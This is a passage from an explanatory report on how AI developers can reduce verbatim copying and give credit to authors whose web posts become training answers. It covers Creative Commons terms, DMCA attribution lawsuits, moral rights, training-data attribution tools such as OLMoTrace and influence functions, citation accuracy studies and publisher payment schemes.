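| Rewriting answers | New answers | Documents memorised fell from 0.17% to 0.07%, in a distillation test | A model has to process every answer and may add errors | Can keep facts, structure and phrases |
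| Early stopping | New answers | Examples memorised fell from 18.4% to 8.3% | 7.8% lower task performance | Much memorisation happens before the stop |
| Goldfish loss | New answers | Articles memorised fell from 84 in 100 to none | A third more tokens to read, with one in four left out | Short passages, edited copies and text the model already knows |
| ParaPO | Older text | Book passages continued closely fell from 15.6% to 1.6% | Most quotation, unless the model has a switch | The memorised text stays in the model |
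| Training on the model's own text | Older text | Exact extraction fell by over 95% | No loss on benchmarks | Tested on Pythia base models, for exact copies only |
| Instruction to be original | Both | Average overlap fell from about 16% to 6% | Less quotation | Copies of 600–700 characters remain |
| Exact-match blocking | Any text on the developer's list | No stored run of ten tokens appears | Blocks quotations and common phrases | Near copies pass |
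| Recitation filter | Text on the provider's list | No separate measurement | Empty or broken-off answers | Long passages of *Sapiens* still came out |

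## What credit authors are owed

Reducing verbatim copying does not give authors any credit. A duty to credit them can come from a licence, a legal right to be named, or the norm against plagiarism. US rules on research misconduct define plagiarism as taking another person's ideas, processes, results or words without appropriate credit, so the norm covers more than copied text.

If an assistant in Germany prints the whole of a Creative Commons-licensed post by Ines Calder, an invented baker, then the licence, her legal right to be named and the norm against plagiarism all apply. In the United States she would have no general right to be named as the author of a text, so she would depend on the licence and the norm. Virginia Woolf's novels are out of copyright in Germany, and no licence or right there requires anyone to name her, but a student who hands in one of her paragraphs as their own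 is still plagiarising. Removing the copyright notice from a web-page template under the MIT licence breaches the licence, though hardly anyone would call that plagiarism.

Copyright does not protect ideas, so if an assistant restates a critic's unusual reading of a novel in new words, the critic can appeal only to the norm of crediting sources.

### What Creative Commons licences require

Stack Exchange and Wikipedia publish their text under Creative Commons Attribution-ShareAlike (CC BY-SA), which lets anyone reuse it, even commercially. Under version 4.0, people who share the text must keep the author's name and any copyright notice supplied with it, link to the source where feasible, identify the licence and say whether they changed the text. If they share an adaptation, such as a translation, they must also license it on the same or compatible terms.

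Credit can take any form that is reasonable for the medium. For a Wikipedia article, a link is enough because the article's history page lists the contributors. Stack Exchange asks for a link to the question and the name of each author, linked to their profile. Its posts are under version 2.5, 3.0 or 4.0 of the CC BY-SA license, depending on their date, so a developer's source record should include the version.

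Duties to credit authors are clearest when a developer publishes the training pairs, because publishing a collection like *LongForm*, which includes Stack Exchange answers, means sharing the posts themselves. If the developer keeps the pairs private, any such duty has to come from sharing the model or its answers.

### Whether a model or an answer is an adaptation

The licence defines an adaptation as material based on the original and modified in a way that requires copyright permission. One argument for counting models as adaptations is that training derives their parameters from the licensed text, and some of that text can be reconstructed from them. The argument against is that a model learns mostly general patterns from a vast number of documents and keeps nothing recognisable of most of them. The best test seems to be whether the model has memorised the text. A model that can recite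 Calder's post contains some of her writing, unlike one that has learned only how forum advice usually sounds.

Even if a model is an adaptation, the ShareAlike condition applies only when someone shares it. A company that releases its model's parameters is sharing the model, but a company that runs an assistant on its own servers gives users only the answers. An answer that repeats Calder's post word for word is a copy and should name her. A close paraphrase may be an adaptation, in which case ShareAlike would apply as well. An answer that gives the same facts in new words is neither a copy nor an adaptation.

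These conditions don't apply where the law allows the use without permission, because the licence leaves such exceptions intact. If a US court decides that training on a post is fair use, the developer doesn't need the licence for the training and doesn't owe credit under it. Whether the assistant's answers are also fair use would need a separate analysis.

Creative Commons published guidance in 2025 that advises AI developers to comply with its licences' conditions where copyright permission is needed, and encourages them to give credit even where it is not. It has also proposed "CC signals", which would let the holder of a collection ask AI developers for credit or some other contribution in return for using it.

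Stack Overflow is the largest Stack Exchange site. In April 2023 its chief executive, Prashanth Chandrasekar, told *Wired* that AI companies breach the site's Creative Commons licence because they cannot credit every contributor whose posts they trained on. A year later the company gave OpenAI access to its data under a partnership in which ChatGPT would credit the Stack Overflow community rather than the person who wrote an answer. Some contributors deleted or defaced their own answers in protest, and the site reversed the changes and suspended accounts. Contributors still own their copyright, but the site's terms give the company broad rights to use their posts commercially, so a developer with a deal may not be relying on the Creative Commons licence at all.

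Lawyers at the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, wrote in 2023 that US courts would more likely than not treat AI training as fair use, and that it was unclear whether mass copying without credit breached Wikipedia's licence. In November 2025 the foundation still asked AI developers to credit Wikipedia's contributors. It is concerned that people who never see where an answer came from will not visit the site, where some of them would have become editors or donors.

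### The US rule against removing an author's name

US law imposes no general duty to credit a text's author, but since 1998 it has restricted the removal of credit that is already there. Section 1202(b) of the copyright statute, part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), covers "copyright management information", which includes the title, the author's name, the terms of use, and links to such information, when they accompany a copy of the work. It prohibits people from intentionally removing this information without permission, or distributing copies knowing that someone has done so, if they know or have reason to know that their action will help or conceal copyright infringement.

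Calder's name in the box beside her post and the licence notice at the foot of the page would probably both count under the statute. When a developer's software extracts the post without them, the developer may be removing them in the statute's sense. Damages range from $2,500 to $25,000 per violation. Li and colleagues kept 41,821 web answers. If a court counted each answer as one violation, the minimum damages would be about $105 million.

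Authors have used the rule in two ways. Under the "output" theory, the violation occurs when an assistant prints someone's work without the notices. Under the "input" theory, it occurs earlier, when the developer strips the notices while preparing the training data.

#### Code without its licence

In *Doe v. GitHub*, programmers sued Microsoft, its code-hosting site GitHub and OpenAI over the coding assistants Copilot and Codex. GitHub suggests thirteen licences to people who publish code there. According to an earlier order in the case, reproduced by FindLaw, eleven of them require copies and derivative works to include the owner's name, a copyright notice and the licence terms. The programmers gave examples of "essentially verbatim" copies of their code that Copilot had produced without any of these.

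In 2024 Judge Jon Tigar dismissed the DMCA claim because the programmers had not plausibly alleged identical copies (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Judge Tigar dismisses DMCA claims for CMI in Doe 1 v. GitHub*, 2024). The question of whether the statute requires identical copies went to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Writers' organisations filed briefs on both sides, with the Authors Guild supporting the programmers and the Authors Alliance supporting the companies (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Doe 1 v. Github*).

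ACT | The App Association (2025), a software trade group that backed neither side, argued that requiring identical copies did not fit Congress's intent. In a law review note, Bersh (2026) defends the requirement for language models because, when a copy is exact, the removal of credit is clear and the developer could technically have avoided it. The requirement would give developers a predictable rule, but it would also let them escape liability when their models change a few words, which exact-match filters tend to cause.

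The appeals court decided the case on different grounds in September 2026. Judge Miller (2026), in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc*, held that the programmers had standing to sue but had not described a violation. In his view, Copilot creates a new work that never contained the notices, rather than removing them from an existing copy of the programmers' code. CCIA's *Doe v. Github* (2026), by a technology trade group that had supported the companies, points out that the ruling does not protect every output, because close similarity can still be circumstantial evidence that someone removed the notices.

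Mullin (2026) argues in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim* that the court was right to stop a narrow provision from becoming a new source of liability. Mullin writes for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that had filed a brief supporting the companies. The court's description of the output as new is easy to accept when Copilot combines common patterns into a function nobody has written before, but less so when the model has memorised a particular programmer's function and prints it nearly unchanged.

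The court refused to consider the input theory because the programmers had forfeited it. Two claims for breach of contract remain in the lower court and may matter more for credit, because they do not depend on whether anyone removed a notice. The day after the ruling, Anthropic cited it in another case, asking the court to reject music publishers' DMCA claim, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports* (2026).

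#### News articles without their bylines

Raw Story and AlterNet, two online news publishers, sued OpenAI in February 2024, accusing it of removing authors' names and other details from thousands of articles before training ChatGPT on them. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Raw Story Copyright, Training Lawsuit, for Now* (2024) reported that Judge Colleen McMahon dismissed the case that November, holding that removing such information without distributing the articles was not a concrete injury. McMahon thought the publishers' real complaint was that OpenAI had used their work without paying, according to Skadden's *Digital Millennium Copyright Act Claims in AI-Training Cases* (2024).

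On 4 December 2026 the Second Circuit, the appeals court that covers New York, revived the case and told the lower court to let the publishers amend their complaint. Raw Story (2026), reporting on its own victory, says the court focused on text extraction, when software takes the words from a web page. The publishers had plausibly alleged that this extraction made unauthorised copies of their articles, which is a traditional copyright injury.

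*US Appeals Court Revives Raw Story's Copyright Case Against OpenAI* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the vote was 2–1. Judge Dennis Jacobs objected that the publishers would have suffered the same harm if their names had stayed attached. His objection is serious because, if the injury is the copying, credit seems to have little to do with it. The majority left open whether losing the attribution information is an injury in itself, which is the question that matters to an author who gives work away in return for credit.

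*The Intercept*, another online publication, had already overcome the same obstacle. Judge Jed Rakoff allowed its removal claim against OpenAI to proceed because courts have long recognised the kind of harm it alleged in copyright suits, according to Loeb & Loeb (2025). He dismissed its separate claim about distributing articles without the information, along with all claims against Microsoft (FindLaw, *The Intercept Media, Inc. v. OpenAI, Inc*). *The New York Times* then cited Rakoff's reasoning to support its own claim (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *New York Times, Book authors cite Judge Rakoff’s opinion*, 2025).

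Both publications are now part of the consolidated litigation in New York. Hurowitz (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Tells Court* that the US Justice Department filed a brief supporting OpenAI in that litigation. OpenAI disputed the DMCA claim in its October brief, and PayAuthors reported at the time that the court had not ruled.

Even if the publishers get into court, they must still connect the removal of the notices to infringement to win. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, in June 2025, Judge Vince Chhabria rejected a similar claim from book authors after finding that Meta's training was fair use. Because the training did not infringe, removing the notices could not have helped or concealed infringement. If other courts follow this reasoning, a developer who wins on fair use will usually defeat a claim over missing credit too.

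The input theory is the greater risk for a developer who trains on found answers, because it concerns what the developer does to a document before training and could apply even if the assistant never recites the answer. Keeping the author's name and licence in a separate record might not be a defence, since the training copy would still lack them, but it would make it harder to argue that the developer meant to conceal anything.

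### The right to be named

Many countries give authors moral rights, which protect their connection with a work rather than their income from it. The Berne Convention, the main copyright treaty, includes the right to claim authorship and the right to object to changes that would harm the author's honour or reputation. It also requires people who quote a work under its quotation exception to mention the source, and the author's name if it appears there.

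An author's right to be credited varies by country. In Germany, authors can decide whether and how a work names them for as long as its copyright lasts. In France, the right never expires. British authors generally have to assert the right before they can enforce it, and it does not cover computer programs or articles written for newspapers. The United States grants the right only for certain works of visual art, which excludes everything an assistant is likely to have learned its answers from.

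Moral rights apply more clearly to copied text than to learned style. If an assistant prints a German poet's verse without naming the poet, the poet can point to a particular work and a missing credit. A new poem that the assistant writes in the same style probably contains none of the poet's work to credit.

An AI assistant can also credit authors with words they did not write. *GEMA v OpenAI*, decided by a Munich court in November 2025, was mainly about song lyrics that OpenAI's models had memorised and reproduced. GEMA, which manages songwriters' rights, won most of the case. It also claimed that ChatGPT had violated the songwriters' general personality right by attributing altered lyrics to them. German courts have long used this right, which is separate from copyright, to protect people from being falsely quoted. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) reports that the court dismissed the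 personality-right claim but does not give the court's reasons, so it is hard to say whether a claim over a different kind of misattribution would succeed.

The claim was about names attached to words the songwriters had not written, so its failure does not mean that an assistant may omit an author's name when it gets the words right. Rewritten answers can also attach names to words their owners did not write. If the rewriting model invents quotations, as Nguyen and colleagues' did, a developer who puts only the source author's name on the answer credits that author with the inventions. CC BY-SA partly addresses this by requiring people to indicate changes and letting an author ask them to remove the credit. An accurate credit for a rewritten answer would be "Based on a post by Ines Calder, with changes" rather than "by Ines Calder".

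### Ideas without their authors

There is much less evidence about uncredited ideas than about copied text, because no software can reliably search for an idea. The best-known study is *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (2025), by Tarun Gupta and Danish Pruthi. They gave 13 experts 50 research documents written by language models and told them to look for existing work that each one resembled, rather than asking how original the documents seemed.

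The experts judged that 12 of the 50 documents (24%) either paraphrased an earlier paper's method step by step or borrowed heavily from existing work. Gupta and Pruthi checked these cases with the earlier papers' authors. The documents did not credit the earlier work, and automated plagiarism detectors were poor at finding the overlap.

The instructions probably explain why the result looks so different from earlier ones. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto had language-processing researchers rate proposals without knowing who had written them. On average, the raters scored the model's ideas 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and other researchers' ideas 4.84. A reader who does not know the source of a borrowed idea will think it is new. The two results are therefore compatible, and the ratings are weak evidence of originality.

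The 24% figure is imprecise because it comes from only 50 documents, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 14% to 37%. People told to look for plagiarism may also be more likely to see it, although checking with the original authors reduces that risk. A fair comparison would put human proposals through the same search, since researchers also reinvent and borrow methods. In principle, a model can also arrive at an existing method independently.

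The study also cannot show where the models learned the ideas. They might have learned them from the earlier papers, from later papers that described them, or from a combination of related work. The study did not examine found text used as answers. It is still reasonable to expect that a model trained on an unusual idea with the author's name removed would learn the idea without the name, especially as models often learn a document's facts without being able to recite it.

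### Whether people credit what they have learned

A common defence of AI developers is that people do not credit everything they have read either. A baker who explains why bread goes stale does not list every book, teacher and colleague they learned this from, and few people would call this dishonest. If an assistant had to name every document that affected its answer, the list could run to millions and would be of little use to the user.

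However, we expect people to credit what they reuse. The same baker may explain staling without naming a source, but should name Calder when printing two paragraphs of her post in a cookbook, and a historian should name the colleague whose unusual theory a chapter depends on. Whether credit is owed depends on whether a particular author contributed something that can be singled out, and whether readers would otherwise credit someone else. The defence is convincing for general knowledge, grammar and common advice, but it does not cover recited passages or distinctive ideas, which are what authors mostly complain about.

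People sometimes forget their sources. In experiments published in 1989, the psychologists Alan Brown and Dana Murphy had participants take turns naming members of a category, then recall their own answers and think of new ones. Some gave other people's answers as their own, despite instructions not to. We tend to judge such unintentional copying less harshly than deliberate plagiarism. A model that learned an idea from scattered pages in pretraining is in a somewhat similar position to those participants.

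A developer who trains on found answers cannot make the same excuse. Each answer usually comes from one document, often with one named author, and the developer's software had access to the name when it extracted the text. If the developer kept these names, it could publish a searchable list of the authors whose work became training answers. Calder could use the list to find her post even if the assistant never repeats a word of it. The list would not show users which of the assistant's answers drew on her advice. If the assistant prints her whole post, the list might not satisfy a licence, so the credit has to appear with the answer.

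## Showing where an answer came from

To show a credit with an answer, a developer has to choose which source to name. It could be a text that contains the same words, a training example that caused the model to give the answer, or a document that supports the answer's claims, and these may be three different sources.

Suppose an assistant trained on a rewritten version of Ines Calder's invented post tells someone, "Keep bread out of the fridge, because it stales fastest just above freezing. Slice the loaf and freeze it instead." A search of the training data might find "fastest just above freezing" in a supermarket's storage guide. If the developer retrained the model without Calder's post and the model no longer recommended the freezer, her post would be a cause of that advice. A food-science textbook that was not in the training data could support both sentences. The textbook is the best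 source for checking the advice, but naming it would not credit Calder.

### Finding the same words in the training data

Searching trillions of words for a phrase requires an index. *Infini-gram* (2024) describes one built on a suffix array, which lists every position in a text, sorted alphabetically by the text starting there. For "wet the crust under the tap", the six entries start with "crust under", "tap", "the crust", "the tap", "under the" and "wet the", in that order. Sorting puts the two occurrences of "the" next to each other, and it does the same for any repeated phrase. Software can therefore find every occurrence by repeatedly halving the part of the list left to search, which takes about 42 halvings for 4.6 trillion positions. On a collection of 1.4 trillion tokens, the software counted a phrase's occurrences in less than 20 milliseconds on average.

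*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Allen Institute for AI uses this index to show people where parts of an answer from its OLMo models appear word for word in the training data. For each token in the answer, the software looks up the text from that token to the end of the answer in the sorted list. The list rarely contains an identical entry, but the entry that shares the longest opening with that text is next to where the text would be, so one lookup finds the longest match starting at that token.

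The software drops matches that lie inside longer ones or run past the end of a sentence. It then keeps about one match for every 20 tokens of the answer, choosing those with the rarest combinations of tokens, which favours long and unusual phrases. Finally, it fetches up to ten documents for each match and lists those most relevant to the conversation first.

In a test on 98 conversations, this took an average of 4.46 seconds per answer. The index covers 3.2 billion documents, including the fine-tuning examples, so a tool like this could show a user that an answer repeats part of a forum post. At seven bytes per token, the index takes up about 32 terabytes. It also requires the complete training data, which most commercial developers keep secret. Outsiders can search the web instead, but in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, exact web searches missed most of the longest book passages that models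 recited.

A match can also point to the wrong author. When an OLMo model wrote a story in the style of Tolkien, OLMoTrace matched "I'm going on an adventure" to a piece of fan fiction. The line is best known from the 2012 film of *The Hobbit*, so credit based on the match would go to a fan instead of the screenwriters.

Exact matching also fails when the wording changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a test in which researchers renamed the variables in code snippets and tried to find the originals. OLMoTrace did better than a rival method on snippets of seven tokens, but on those longer than 15 tokens, its score for ranking the true source was 30 to 45 points lower than the rival's. Each new name breaks a long match into short ones that many other files share. Paraphrasing breaks up matches in prose the same way, and when an idea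 is restated in entirely new words, there is nothing to match.

Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn users not to treat the documents as causes of the answer or as evidence for it.

### Estimating which examples caused an answer

The most direct way to find out whether a training example caused an answer is to remove it, retrain the model and see what changes. Doing this for every example would be far too expensive, so researchers estimate the result with influence functions. In the ideal case, training ends when the pulls of all the examples on the model's parameters balance. Removing an example *z* takes away its pull, and the parameters settle at a new balance. The influence of *z* on an answer *q* is

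$$I(z,q) = \nabla L(q)^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla L(z)$$

- ∇*L*(*z*) is the gradient of the loss on the training example, which represents its pull on each parameter.
- *H*, the Hessian, measures how sharply the average training loss curves as the parameters change. Its inverse, *H*⁻¹, converts the missing pull into a movement of the parameters. Where the loss is nearly flat, a small pull moves them a long way.
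- ∇*L*(*q*) is the gradient of the loss on the answer, which shows how that movement would affect the answer.

A positive score means removing the example would make the answer less likely. To estimate the change in loss, researchers divide the score by the number of training examples. In a model with a single parameter, gradients of 0.2 and 0.3 and a curvature of 0.5 give a score of 0.12. With 10,000 training examples, removing the example would raise the loss on the answer by about 0.000012.

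The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, which rarely happens with language models. It also estimates the effect of only one removal at a time. If the training data included copies of Calder's post from ten websites, removing any one copy might change almost nothing, so each could get a low score even if the model had learned the advice from them.

#### Cost and scale

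Heo, Rosser and Kim (2026) report in *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* that one example's gradient takes up 16 gigabytes for a model with 8 billion parameters. At that size, storing the gradients for the 41,821 web answers in the original backtranslation experiment would take about 670 terabytes. Heo and colleagues compressed each gradient to less than 16 kilobytes, which would reduce the total to under a gigabyte. On fine-tuned models of up to 32 billion parameters, their compressed scores matched the uncompressed estimates about as well as those from rival methods that used over 100 times as much storage. They did not compare the estimates for these models with actual retraining.

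*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) applied influence functions to a model with 52 billion parameters. The largest application by amount of text seems to be *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024), which scored all 365 million passages used to pretrain an 8-billion-parameter model. The largest by model size seems to be *LoRIF* (2026), by Li, Le and colleagues, which scored 3.8 million fine-tuning examples for the 70-billion-parameter model Apertus. The LoRIF case is closer to what a developer using found answers would need. Its most accurate version used an index of about 1.3 terabytes and took 14 minutes to score 1,000 answers. Building the index also required computing a gradient for every example.

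#### Agreement with retraining

To check the estimates, researchers train many copies of a small model on random subsets of the data. They add up the influence scores for each subset to predict how the copies will differ on a given answer, then calculate the rank correlation between the predictions and the results. Li, Le and colleagues' method scored 0.34 on the small model GPT-2. A more exact method scored 0.39 but took 20 hours to process 487 queries, while theirs took under five minutes. Comparing gradients without the curvature term scored 0.06.

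They also removed 50 examples from a small training set, one at a time, and retrained the model repeatedly. The correlation between the estimated and actual effects was 0.40, so the estimates accounted for only about 16% of the variation in rank. For the 70-billion-parameter model, they had another model rate how relevant the top training example was to each answer, and the average rating was 2.9 out of 5.

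Much better estimates are possible at small scale. Estimates from the method in *MAGIC* (2025) matched the results of retraining almost perfectly when researchers removed 1% of the data, but less well when they removed 20%. The method is also hard to apply to many answers at once. *STRIDE* (2026) reports better results than earlier methods on models pretrained from scratch with up to 1.38 billion parameters. One of those earlier methods had a correlation of only about 0.07 at that size.

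#### Whether influential examples contain the fact

A training example can get a high score without stating what the model said. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on Wikipedia and identified facts it had learned, such as that Warsaw is the capital of Poland. They then removed the sentences that mentioned both parts of each fact, along with some that mentioned only one, and trained a new model. Among 3,221 facts with enough mentions in the original data, accuracy fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%. The new model could still often get the answer from less direct evidence or a good guess.

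For 261 facts, the first model answered correctly and the second did not, so the removed sentences evidently mattered. Even for these facts, at most 26% of the ten most influential sentences mentioned both parts of the fact. With one of the methods, 66% mentioned only one part, and some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." These models were very small by current standards. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) describes earlier work in which the gap between influential passages and those that state the fact narrowed as models grew.

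The indirect examples may be real causes, because a model can learn about Warsaw from thousands of sentences that never call it a capital. Influence scores are therefore more useful for investigating a model's behaviour than for choosing one author to name. A list of fragments would not help a reader, and Calder could lose credit to people who only mentioned bread.

### Citing pages the assistant has read

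An assistant with web search can fetch pages, read them alongside the question and link to them in its answer. Readers can then check the answer's claims, and the pages' authors may get visitors. The assistant's use of the pages raises its own copyright questions.

These citations are often inaccurate. In 2023, Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang tested four AI search engines and found that 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to, and 51.5% of sentences were fully supported by their citations. In March 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and link. The tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly. In October 2025, the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published a study of about 3,000 AI answers to news questions and reported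 serious sourcing problems in 31% of them. Current assistants may do better than the older ones in these tests.

Even when a page supports the answer, the assistant may not have used it. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026) points out that retrieved pages often overlap with a model's training data. The model can then answer from memory, and the result looks the same as if it had relied on the page. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) tested software that tries to measure how much each part of a prompt contributed to the answer, and every method did little better than chance at telling retrieved information from what the model already knew.

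Another option is to ask the assistant where its answer came from. In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) gave four open models a one-sentence document and a question, then asked whether the answer had come from the document or from the model's own knowledge. In some runs, they replaced the document after the model had answered but before they asked about the source, and the model's reply about the source never changed.

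They then experimented with the cache, the intermediate results that a model stores for each token as it reads and writes. They copied the cache for a question and answer from a run with a supporting document into a run where the document was irrelevant. The wording of the question and answer was identical, but the model now always attributed its answer to the document. Its attribution therefore depended on information stored when it produced the answer, not on rereading the document.

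This is better than an invented explanation, but the trace may record only that a relevant document was present, not that the model used it. The experiment also cannot show how often such replies are correct, because Afendulev and colleagues kept only runs where the model originally gave the reply they expected.

A supporting source found after the assistant has answered is still useful to a reader, but its label is misleading if it implies that the assistant learned the answer there. If an assistant learned from Calder's post to recommend freezing bread, then cites a university web page with the same advice, it has credited the wrong source.

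### Training a model to name its sources

Models without special training are bad at citing from memory. *Cite Pretrain* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) mentions earlier studies in which models invented 86% to 91% of the references, and 24% to 46% of the real ones did not match the claim.

Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, tried to teach a small model to cite the document each answer came from. They created 100,000 documents of facts about invented people and gave each document an identifier made from parts of the people's surnames, such as "bro-goo-aus-joh". They continued pretraining the model on all the documents, with the identifiers included. They then fine-tuned it on questions about half of the documents, with each answer followed by the document's identifier, and tested it on questions about the other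 half.

When the identifier followed every sentence, the model answered 88.8% of the questions correctly, and for 47.3% of those its first choice of source document was right. Repeating the identifier this often increased the training text by about 80%. Putting it only at the end of each document worked poorly unless the model also learned to recite the rest of the document before giving the identifier, which would add verbatim copying in order to give credit.

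Real documents are harder because they discuss the same facts in different ways. Huang and colleagues used page titles as identifiers. They compared adding the title to the text with a more active method, in which other models wrote questions about each document and answers that cited it. The table shows the share of correct citations for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and for GPT-4.1 without special training.

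| Source of the answers | Title added | Active method | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 24.1% | 30.9% | 23.0% |
| Web pages | 8.9% | 29.3% | 0.0% |
| Scientific papers | 2.4% | 32.6% | 0.0% |
| Newly invented documents | 2.4% | 24.4% | Not tested |

The zeros for GPT-4.1 are partly due to the test. Some of the web pages had no usable title, so a model supplied titles that GPT-4.1 could not have known. The researchers restricted the Qwen model to real titles but could not do this with GPT-4.1. Even so, no more than a third of the trained model's citations were right.

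Repeating the documents in training did not solve the problem. In a separate test on the invented documents, more passes over the text let the model identify 74.6% of them from their full text, up from 27.0%. But when it had only a question and its own answer, its accuracy at identifying the source fell from 7.8% to 6.0%, compared with 54.2% under the active method. The model evidently has to practise connecting facts with sources, and the extra practice text was seven times as long as the original documents.

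Huang and colleagues also compared citing from memory with citing retrieved pages. Memory worked better when the search results were poor and retrieval when they were good, but combining the two was generally best.

#### Quoting instead of citing

Zhang, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable by Design*, instead taught models to use the wording of a trusted source, a method they called Quote-Tuning. They sampled several answers to each question, measured how many of each answer's 25-character strings appeared in Wikipedia, and used preference training to favour answers with more matches. For a Llama 2 assistant, the average share of matching strings rose from 34.9% to 54.5%, and answer quality stayed about the same or improved slightly.

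Before this training, the model answered that LeBron James had won the most NBA Most Valuable Player awards. Afterwards it correctly named Kareem Abdul-Jabbar, who, according to Wikipedia, "has won the award a record six times".

The quotations have no quotation marks and don't name the article they came from, so a reader needs separate software to find them. Some matches are only common phrases, since 25 characters is about four or five words. Quote-Tuning is nearly the reverse of ParaPO, the method described earlier that trains a model to prefer paraphrases. A developer could use both by rewarding quotations from one approved collection and discouraging quotations from other sources, but an unmarked quotation still gives its author no credit.

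### An identifier for every found answer

A developer who keeps a source record for every found answer could give each pair an identifier and train the model to produce it after the answer. For Calder's post, the data might look like this:

| Part | Content | Does the model learn to write it? |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Why does my sourdough go stale so quickly? | No |
| Answer | The post, or a rewritten version | Yes |
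| Identifier | bread-fridge-freezer | Yes |
| Source record | Ines Calder, link, date, licence, changes made | No |

If *x* is the instruction, *y* the answer and *c* the identifier, the loss becomes

$$L = -\log p(y \mid x) - \log p(c \mid x, y)$$

The new term rewards the model for naming the source after it has written the answer. The other term is unchanged, so the model is just as likely to copy the post. In use, software would look up the identifier in the source record and display "Based on a post by Ines Calder, with changes".

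No published experiment seems to have tested this on found answers. The results from Khalifa and colleagues suggest that one pair per post would not be enough for the model to cite Calder when someone asks about baguettes instead of sourdough. The developer should write several questions for each post, with differently worded answers and the same identifier. Some questions should start from the source, such as "What does the bread-fridge-freezer post recommend for a hard loaf?" The 41,821 web answers contain at most about 30 million tokens, so adding even seven times as much text would be little compared with pretraining. Varied answers also help a model learn a post's facts, so the developer should leave out posts with sensitive personal details.

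The software can stop the model inventing identifiers by allowing only those on the list, but the model could still choose the wrong one. A false credit could do more harm than a missing one, for example if the assistant gave dangerous advice about mouldy bread under Calder's name. The software should therefore compare the answer with the original post before showing a credit, and drop the credit if the post doesn't support the answer.

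The developer also has to keep the assistant from crediting Calder for common knowledge, such as the role of starch in staling. The developer could search the training data for other documents that say the same thing, and reserve credit for recognisable wording or for advice found in very few places. For general facts, a link for further reading would be more honest than a credit. No search can settle every case, and a developer that is too strict about rarity would deny credit to people whose good advice had spread widely.

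An answer may also combine several sources. The model could attach an identifier to each statement. Huang and colleagues had their model do this for long answers, but only about 30% of the citations were correct. If three bakers recommend freezing sliced bread, a model trained to give one identifier might always name the same baker. Khalifa and colleagues avoided this problem by putting each fact in only one document.

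Some authors don't want to be named. Someone who described an illness on a forum ten years ago may not want an assistant to send strangers to the post. This is a good reason to train the model on a neutral identifier instead of a name. If Calder asks for anonymity, the developer can change the identifier's record to "a contributor to a cooking forum" without retraining the model.

After the assistant answers, software can search the original posts for the closest one, which is simpler than teaching the model identifiers. Because the collection is small and the developer holds all of it, the search could use both exact wording and meaning. Neither the search nor an identifier that the model has learned to associate with a topic can show that a post caused the answer. A developer should test the search first and train on identifiers only if identifiers give the right source more often.

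### Records and payments outside the answer

Dataset documentation lists where a collection came from, who made it and what licences apply. It helps other developers more than users, and it is often incomplete or wrong. In 2023 the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers led by Shayne Longpre, audited more than 1,800 text datasets used for fine-tuning. On popular hosting sites, more than 70% had no licence listed, and more than half of the listed licences were wrong. The group traced many datasets to their original sources and corrected the records.

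The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. The rule has applied to new models since August 2025, and developers of older ones have until August 2027 to comply. In the European Commission's template, developers name the large public datasets they used, and most companies also list the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, ranked by the amount of content taken. Calder could use the summary to find out whether a developer had used a large forum, but a small one might not appear. She could not use it to find out whether her post became a training answer. No study seems to have tested whether these summaries help authors get credit or payment.

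Some companies pay publishers according to how their answers use sources. In August 2025 the search company Perplexity announced a $42.5 million pool for publishers, with payments based on visits to their pages, citations in its answers and use by its software agents. ProRata, a start-up, says it gives publishers half the revenue from its search engine, divided according to how much each source contributed to the answers. These schemes pay for pages that an assistant retrieves, so Calder would get nothing for advice that a model had learned in training. Neither company seems to have published a test of whether the money goes to the sources that shaped the answers.

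Influence functions could in principle extend such payments to training data, but Sindlinger and colleagues warn that wrong estimates could make the payments unfair. In their tests, a scheme that paid for the highest scores would have rewarded whoever wrote "Buenos Aires, October 23." People could also try to write text that scores well. These problems would remain even if the scores took little compute to calculate.

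A developer can avoid the estimates for found answers by paying a flat fee for each post it uses, since it already has a list of those posts. If it set aside $100,000 for the 41,821 web answers, the fee would be about $2.39 per answer, which is probably less than it would cost to find Calder and send her the money.

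## Judging the copyright position

Whether a developer must pay Ines Calder for her forum post depends first on whether the developer needed her permission to use it. Building and running an assistant can involve copying at several points, and a court may allow copying at one point but forbid it at another.

### Copying, storing, printing and fetching

Verfassungsblog (2025), a website on public law, divides AI copyright disputes into questions about training, the model itself and the model's output. Assistants that search the web add another kind of copying, because they download pages to answer questions.

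| Act | What happens to Calder's post | Main legal question |
|---|---|---|
| Copying to train | Software downloads the post, makes a training pair from it and trains the model on the pair | Does an exception to copyright cover these copies? |
| Holding text in the model | The model memorises some of her sentences | Is the model itself a copy? |
| Printing text | The assistant gives a user those sentences | Is the developer or the user responsible? |
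| Fetching pages | The assistant downloads the post today and answers from it | Does the answer replace a visit to the page? |
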